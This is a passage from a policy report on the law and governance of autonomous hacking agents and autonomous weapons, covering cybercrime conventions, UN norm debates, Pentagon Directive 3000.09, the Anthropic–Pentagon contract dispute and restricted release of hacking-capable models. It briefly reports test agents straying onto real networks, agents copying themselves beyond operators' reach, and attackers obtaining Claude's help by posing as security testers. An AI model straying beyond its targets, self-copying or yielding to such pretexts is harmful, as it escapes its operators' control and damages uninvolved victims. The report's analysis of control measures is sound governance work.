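The law is clearest for a criminal group that uses an open-weight model. Anyone who uses an agent to break into a company's systems intends to enter them without permission, even if the software chooses each step. If the agent also attacks a company the group had never heard of, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the group intended that attack, but could still charge it with the break-in it did intend.

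Unlike these criminals, the testers whose agents attacked real systems in 2026 did not mean to break into anyone's network, so the offences in the conventions would probably not apply to them.

The rules hardly apply to whoever published the model. Both conventions cover people who supply hacking programs, but only if the program is primarily for committing such crimes and the supplier intends someone to use it that way. Publishing a general-purpose language model meets neither condition. The developer of ARTEX, the framework that attackers adopted in 2026, released it for security testing, and the conventions exempt tools made for authorised testing. The Wassenaar controls would not stop a free download either.

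In practice the main obstacle is finding and arresting the criminals. In June 2025 ransomware locked Tonga's national health information system, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware group, but arresting a group's members is much harder than identifying the group if another country shelters them.

The territory norm is weak here because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit. A government could therefore claim that the norm does not cover an ordinary criminal gang. Another of the 11 norms is more useful, because it says states should respond to requests to stop attacks from their territory on another country's critical infrastructure. But it is also voluntary, and it does not cover an attack on a small shop.

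### A company sells autonomous break-ins

Suppose a company runs a website where customers name a target, and an agent breaks in and returns the files. If the company knowingly serves criminals, prosecutors can use the same laws on hacking tools and helping commit a crime. If the customer is a police force with a court order, the service may be legal in that country, but breaking into a computer abroad may still violate the law there.

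Export controls depend on how the company delivers the service. If it is based in a Wassenaar country, it would probably need a licence to send its control software to a foreign customer. If the customer only uses the software through a website, the software may never leave the country, and American regulators have generally not treated such use as an export. A company in a country outside the arrangement may face no such control. Israel, a centre of the spyware industry, is not a member, though it has adopted much of the control list in its own law.

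The Pall Mall Process comes closest to addressing the risks of autonomy. Under its principle of "precision", developers and users of hacking tools should avoid or reduce unintended consequences. An agent that attacks a customer's target and also three of the target's suppliers would clearly breach that principle. But the Process does not define what precision requires of software that chooses its own route, and no court enforces the principle.

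The new industry guidelines are a good opportunity to fill this gap. They could recommend that sellers check who owns a target, block the agent's access to all other systems and record everything it does. Voluntary guidelines will not restrain a company that sells to criminals, but they could influence companies that want contracts with the governments supporting the process.

### Four positions on a cyber treaty

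The United States rejects a treaty on hacking. In July its delegate said that a legally binding agreement was "impossible" as long as some members were attacking others, and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". Such attacks alone are a poor reason to refuse a treaty, because states negotiate arms control mainly with countries they distrust. A better reason is that nobody could check whether the parties were complying.

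Russia wants a universal convention on "international information security". In 2025 it denied that international law applies automatically and unconditionally to the digital sphere, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Its idea of security is broader than protecting computers. The threats it listed that July included satellite internet that it said certain countries had used to incite protests. Western governments have long suspected that such a treaty would help states justify censorship.

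China and Russia were among 11 countries that supported such a convention in 2025. In July 2026, China called for new international rules that take account of emerging technologies. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns that AI is making cyberattacks and conflicts between countries more likely by lowering the threshold for them.

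The European Union wants states to implement the 11 norms and apply existing law. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists practical work on what AI means for cybersecurity among the EU's priorities for the Global Mechanism. The EU is more interested than the United States in discussing AI at the UN, but it has not asked for a treaty.

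This long dispute makes a narrower agreement on autonomous hacking difficult. Supporters of existing norms fear that any new rule would make Russia's treaty more likely. Russia did not include autonomous tools among the specific threats it proposed for discussion in July. It was more concerned about technology companies working for foreign armed forces, hidden access built into products, and satellites.

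The division of work between UN forums makes things worse, because a government that wanted to discuss military hacking agents could be told in each forum, with good reason, to raise them in another. The CCW leaves out nearly all hacking. Estonia told the Global Mechanism that the Mechanism was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance, and New Zealand asked it not to duplicate other UN work on AI. But the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance deals only with non-military uses.

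### Could hospitals and nuclear command be off limits?

At the December meetings, several governments, including the EU's members, asked for work on healthcare. A clear promise never to hack hospitals would improve on the present norm if it also covered accidental damage. States would then have to take precautions, and could not excuse the damage by saying they had meant to attack someone else.

An agent would still need to recognise a hospital's computers. The ICRC has been developing a "digital emblem", an electronic equivalent of the red cross on an ambulance. A hospital would attach a verifiable marker to its systems, and an attacker's software could check for it before acting. This suits autonomous tools because a program can make the same check every time. But the marker could also show criminals which systems belong to hospitals, and it would not protect a hospital from an attack on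 an unmarked supplier it depends on.

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig proposed that states agree not to intrude into each other's nuclear command systems. AI agents have since strengthened the case for such an agreement, because an agent might enter one of these systems without recognizing it.

A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. The two countries promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. A list of buildings reveals fairly little, but a list of the networks that control nuclear weapons would be very useful to an attacker, especially as many of those networks also serve conventional forces.

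States could make the promise without exchanging lists. Each would use its own intelligence to decide which foreign networks its agents should be programmed to avoid. Mistakes would still happen, and a state that found an intruder could not be sure whether it was there by accident. But each nuclear power has a strong interest in keeping its rivals confident that they could detect a real attack, so even an unverified promise would be worth having.

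### A way to stop, and a list of targets

Some malicious programs have had built-in limits. Stuxnet's designers set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. WannaCry checked whether a particular web address existed, and its spread slowed sharply in 2017 after the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, not knowing the effect this would have. Because someone other than the attacker can trigger a stop function, armed forces may be reluctant to add one that an enemy could find.

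In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), Perri Adams, Dave Aitel and colleagues urged governments to test their hacking tools, avoid indiscriminate targeting and constrain automation. Operators' ability to stop an AI agent would depend on where its model runs. They can shut the model down if it runs on their own servers, though code the agent has left on other machines may keep working. If the agent has copied itself and its model onto a victim's computers, the operators may be unable to reach it. A rule against self-copying agents would therefore do more to keep agents under control than a general requirement for an off switch.

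Operators should also not rely on the agent to obey a list of permitted targets. They could route all its traffic through a separate program that blocks every address not on the list. This would have prevented many of the accidents during tests in 2026. It would be less reliable for computers in the cloud, where one address can serve many customers, and attackers would lose some of their best routes, which often run through suppliers.

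Other states could not easily verify these precautions. But an intelligence service has its own reasons to adopt them, because a software agent that strays from its targets is more likely to get caught and to reveal valuable exploits. The precautions are therefore more likely to spread as professional practice than through a treaty, at least among services that care about staying hidden.

### What could the United States and China agree on?

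The United States and China made a narrow agreement on hacking in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The American security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun about a year before the promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, but it did not last, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

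The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their leaders made their promise about nuclear weapons that November. The tone at the UN in July 2026 was much less friendly. The American delegate warned that countries using hacking to hurt others would "pay a heavy price". China accused "a certain country" of openly developing the means to destroy other states' infrastructure, and said it would take all measures necessary to protect itself.

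China also proposed a global system for testing the risks of large AI models, which the two sides could discuss. A common test of hacking ability would help governments compare models before release. It would be especially useful if China took part, since Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. But a realistic test needs recent, dangerous exploits, which neither government would want to show the other. They could start by agreeing on what to measure and letting each country run its own tests.

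Türkiye's proposal to share information about AI incidents would be even easier. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese network, a quick message could stop China from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government. The UN directory already provides contacts for such a message. A military or intelligence service would be much less willing to send one, because it would have to admit to the operation. The two countries would therefore do best to begin with accidents at companies.

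## What limits do governments and AI companies set on their own?

Governments and companies can limit what they build, use or sell without waiting for a treaty. The US Defense Department requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their most capable models for hacking. Such limits can take effect within days, but the government or company that sets them can also drop them. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded a supplier that refused to drop its limits.

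### Which American weapons need senior approval

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version also does neither, but it requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applies. The table applies the rules to six examples.

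| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against equipment |
| Gun on a base that fires at approaching people while a guard can stop it | Yes | The exemption for supervised defences covers only attacks on equipment |
| Drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
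| The same drone with an added mode for finding its own targets | Yes | It now has an autonomous mode |
| Device that automatically stalls vehicles' engines with radio waves | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Hacking agent | No | The directive excludes cyber tools |

The fourth example matters most for drones like those flying in Ukraine, because a software update alone can require a review. The exemption for supervised defences reflects long experience with them, though one such system, a Patriot battery, shot down a British aircraft in 2003.

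### What the reviewers check

A weapon that needs senior approval goes through two reviews. The first takes place before formal development and involves the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design will let the weapon finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or request instructions. They also check how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and whether the plans for testing are adequate. In the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials require test results rather than test plans. They also need a completed legal review, trained operators, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

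The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that need no senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After software changes, they must check that the safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require two new senior reviews.

The directive requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability. It does not set a maximum error rate. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from torpedoes to aircraft, but it means two weapons could both pass with very different risks to civilians.

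The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as a significant loophole. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But the exception is broad, because wartime is when the department will most want new weapons quickly.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019 no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

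### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

Under the directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force, so a programmer's choices are not enough. But the glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase leaves open whether a person must judge each target or only the decision to launch, what information they need, and how many weapons one operator may supervise.

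Some flexibility is necessary because air defence leaves people little time to react, but the department could still have set minimum requirements for each type of weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would write the review process into law. It would also require that:

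- operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack
- a fail-safe allows manual control
- the weapon keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- the department collects reports of failures and near misses.

The records would help investigators more than anything in the present directive. The rule on intervention would be harder to apply when jamming has cut the operator's link. A drone could comply by abandoning its attack when it loses contact, but that would remove much of its military value.

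The bill makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected. That year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version of the bill was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

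### The 90-day rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The deadline fell on 3 September, the same week that governments in Geneva finished their report on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It is not known what, if anything, has changed, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

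The memorandum hints at what the new version may say. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could be meant to include a senior review. The department could meet both aims by testing systems faster, but not by skipping the tests.

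Senator Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that 90 days was enough to study the risks (Gallego, 2026). In his letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, because an ally might then bar American forces from its bases or airspace.

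Analysts disagree about how much needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions but keeping the basic approach. CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain" (the connected sensors, software and weapons that find and strike a target) as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting software under the directive even when a person approves every strike. It would fill a gap but give the reviewers far more work.

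### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive was under revision, the Pentagon began creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and use drones faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers, 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for initial operation, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

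The command's work involves less autonomy than its name suggests. Its mission covers "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which include drones that people pilot remotely. The published mission statement does not change the rules on human judgement. But the new command will have a strong interest in quick approvals, and the officials who conduct the senior reviews will have to resist that pressure.

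Such a command needs authority from Congress. The Senate committee had already recommended a similar one in June. If Congress does not pass a law in time, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

### Britain and China

Britain's defence ministry published its policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. Rules issued in 2024 cover how the armed forces should develop and test AI, and make a senior officer in each part of the ministry responsible for it. The American directive is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon, and when.

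In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked all states to ensure that people keep control of weapons. It has not published an internal procedure comparable to the Pentagon's, so critics who can read and attack the American waiver cannot find out whether a Chinese general needs anyone's approval to field a comparable autonomous weapon.

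### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known company limits were in Anthropic's contracts for military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes both sides. The table lists the main events.

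| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders the department to require "any lawful use" terms from AI suppliers |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
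| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco finds one of two designations unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. His position is close to the directive's, which also makes approval depend on tests, but Anthropic wanted a say in when the technology was ready.

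The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. It objected to a supplier setting the limits. The June memorandum made that objection general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, noted that people largely saw this clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

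The Pentagon was right that elected officials, not a company, should decide how a country fights, and no commander can rely on software that its supplier might withdraw during a battle. These are good reasons to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, because that label also restricted which models other contractors could use for Pentagon work.

The appeals court disagreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court ruled on the exclusion of a supplier and did not decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The San Francisco decision concerned a different legal basis, so the two rulings do not contradict each other.

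The technology industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

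### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the extract it published rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement would hold the Pentagon to the policies in force at the time of the agreement, even if the Pentagon later relaxed them.

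This clause restricts less than it seems to, because the 2023 directive requires "appropriate" judgement, not a person's approval of each target. A weapon that passed the senior reviews could arguably satisfy the contract too. OpenAI's other, more concrete condition was that its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons themselves, so a drone that had lost its radio link could not use them. The models could still help choose targets before a drone took off.

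Elon Musk's company xAI had also agreed in February to allow any lawful use of its AI on classified systems. Press reports in April described a similar agreement with Google. The reported agreement said that Google's AI was not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. The Pentagon therefore still had other suppliers after Anthropic refused.

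All these terms cover large general-purpose models, which most autonomous weapons do not use. An army can build a weapon like the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia without permission from any leading AI company. The companies' terms may matter more as armed forces use large models to plan attacks and coordinate many drones.

### Who may use the strongest hacking models

Companies have more influence over hacking, because their general-purpose models can do the hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a few dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software first. This is called restricted or staged release.

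OpenAI relies more on checking users. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, its models refuse fewer requests from people who verify their identity and do defensive work. Other users get a version that blocks more of the requests an attacker might make. The company also watches for patterns of misuse and can close accounts.

These checks are difficult because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A security tester needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got help from Claude by posing as security testers. Verifying a user's identity makes this riskier for the attacker. But British officials found in autumn 2026 that attackers were also buying illegally resold access, and a resold account may have passed every check when its original owner opened it.

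Restrictions also keep out people who need the models for defence. A large software company can get on a list of approved partners much more easily than a volunteer who maintains one small program that thousands of hospitals use. An AI company choosing its partners also tends to favour its own customers and country.

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review 30 days before full public release, NTD reports. A month is enough to test what a model can do, since the best models can get through the hardest British test network in less than a day, but it is too short to fix every flaw the models might find.

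### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and prove that messages are genuine. According to Digg's summary of the report, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

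On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, but argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) points out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause at two American companies would not stop a Chinese laboratory from finding the same weakness, and it might delay the design of a replacement.

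The agency's position is awkward because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. It would have reason to want to learn of a weakness early, whether or not it planned to get it fixed. If only the agency and two companies know the details, everyone else has to trust the agency to put repair first.

Secrecy also protects cryptography less well than ordinary software, because weaknesses take longer to fix. A browser's maker can repair a flaw in days, but replacing a widely used encryption method usually takes years, since thousands of companies have to change their products and systems, including phones, satellites and banking systems. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about half a year, so other people may be able to find the same weaknesses long before the replacement is complete.

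### How far one actor's limits reach

A limit set by one organisation works best when that organisation controls something others cannot easily get. For a few months, only Anthropic could decide who used Mythos, which gave software makers time to repair flaws. Its contract with the Pentagon gave it much less power, because other companies were ready to replace it. The June memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI, which they can run without any supplier's permission.

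Limits a government sets for its own forces can last longer if they also serve its interests. No army wants weapons that attack its own troops, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep its testing rules even if no rival has any. It has less reason to keep rules that mainly protect foreign civilians or slow an attack, so it is more important to check whether the revised directive still includes those.

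One country's limit can also lead to a treaty. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and three years later the two countries joined others in a ban. American generals had come to think the weapons had little military use, which made them easy to give up. The Pentagon is now building a command around drones, so a similar American renunciation of autonomous weapons is very unlikely. A narrower promise, such as never letting these weapons target people, would require the United States to give up less and would be easier for other governments to copy.
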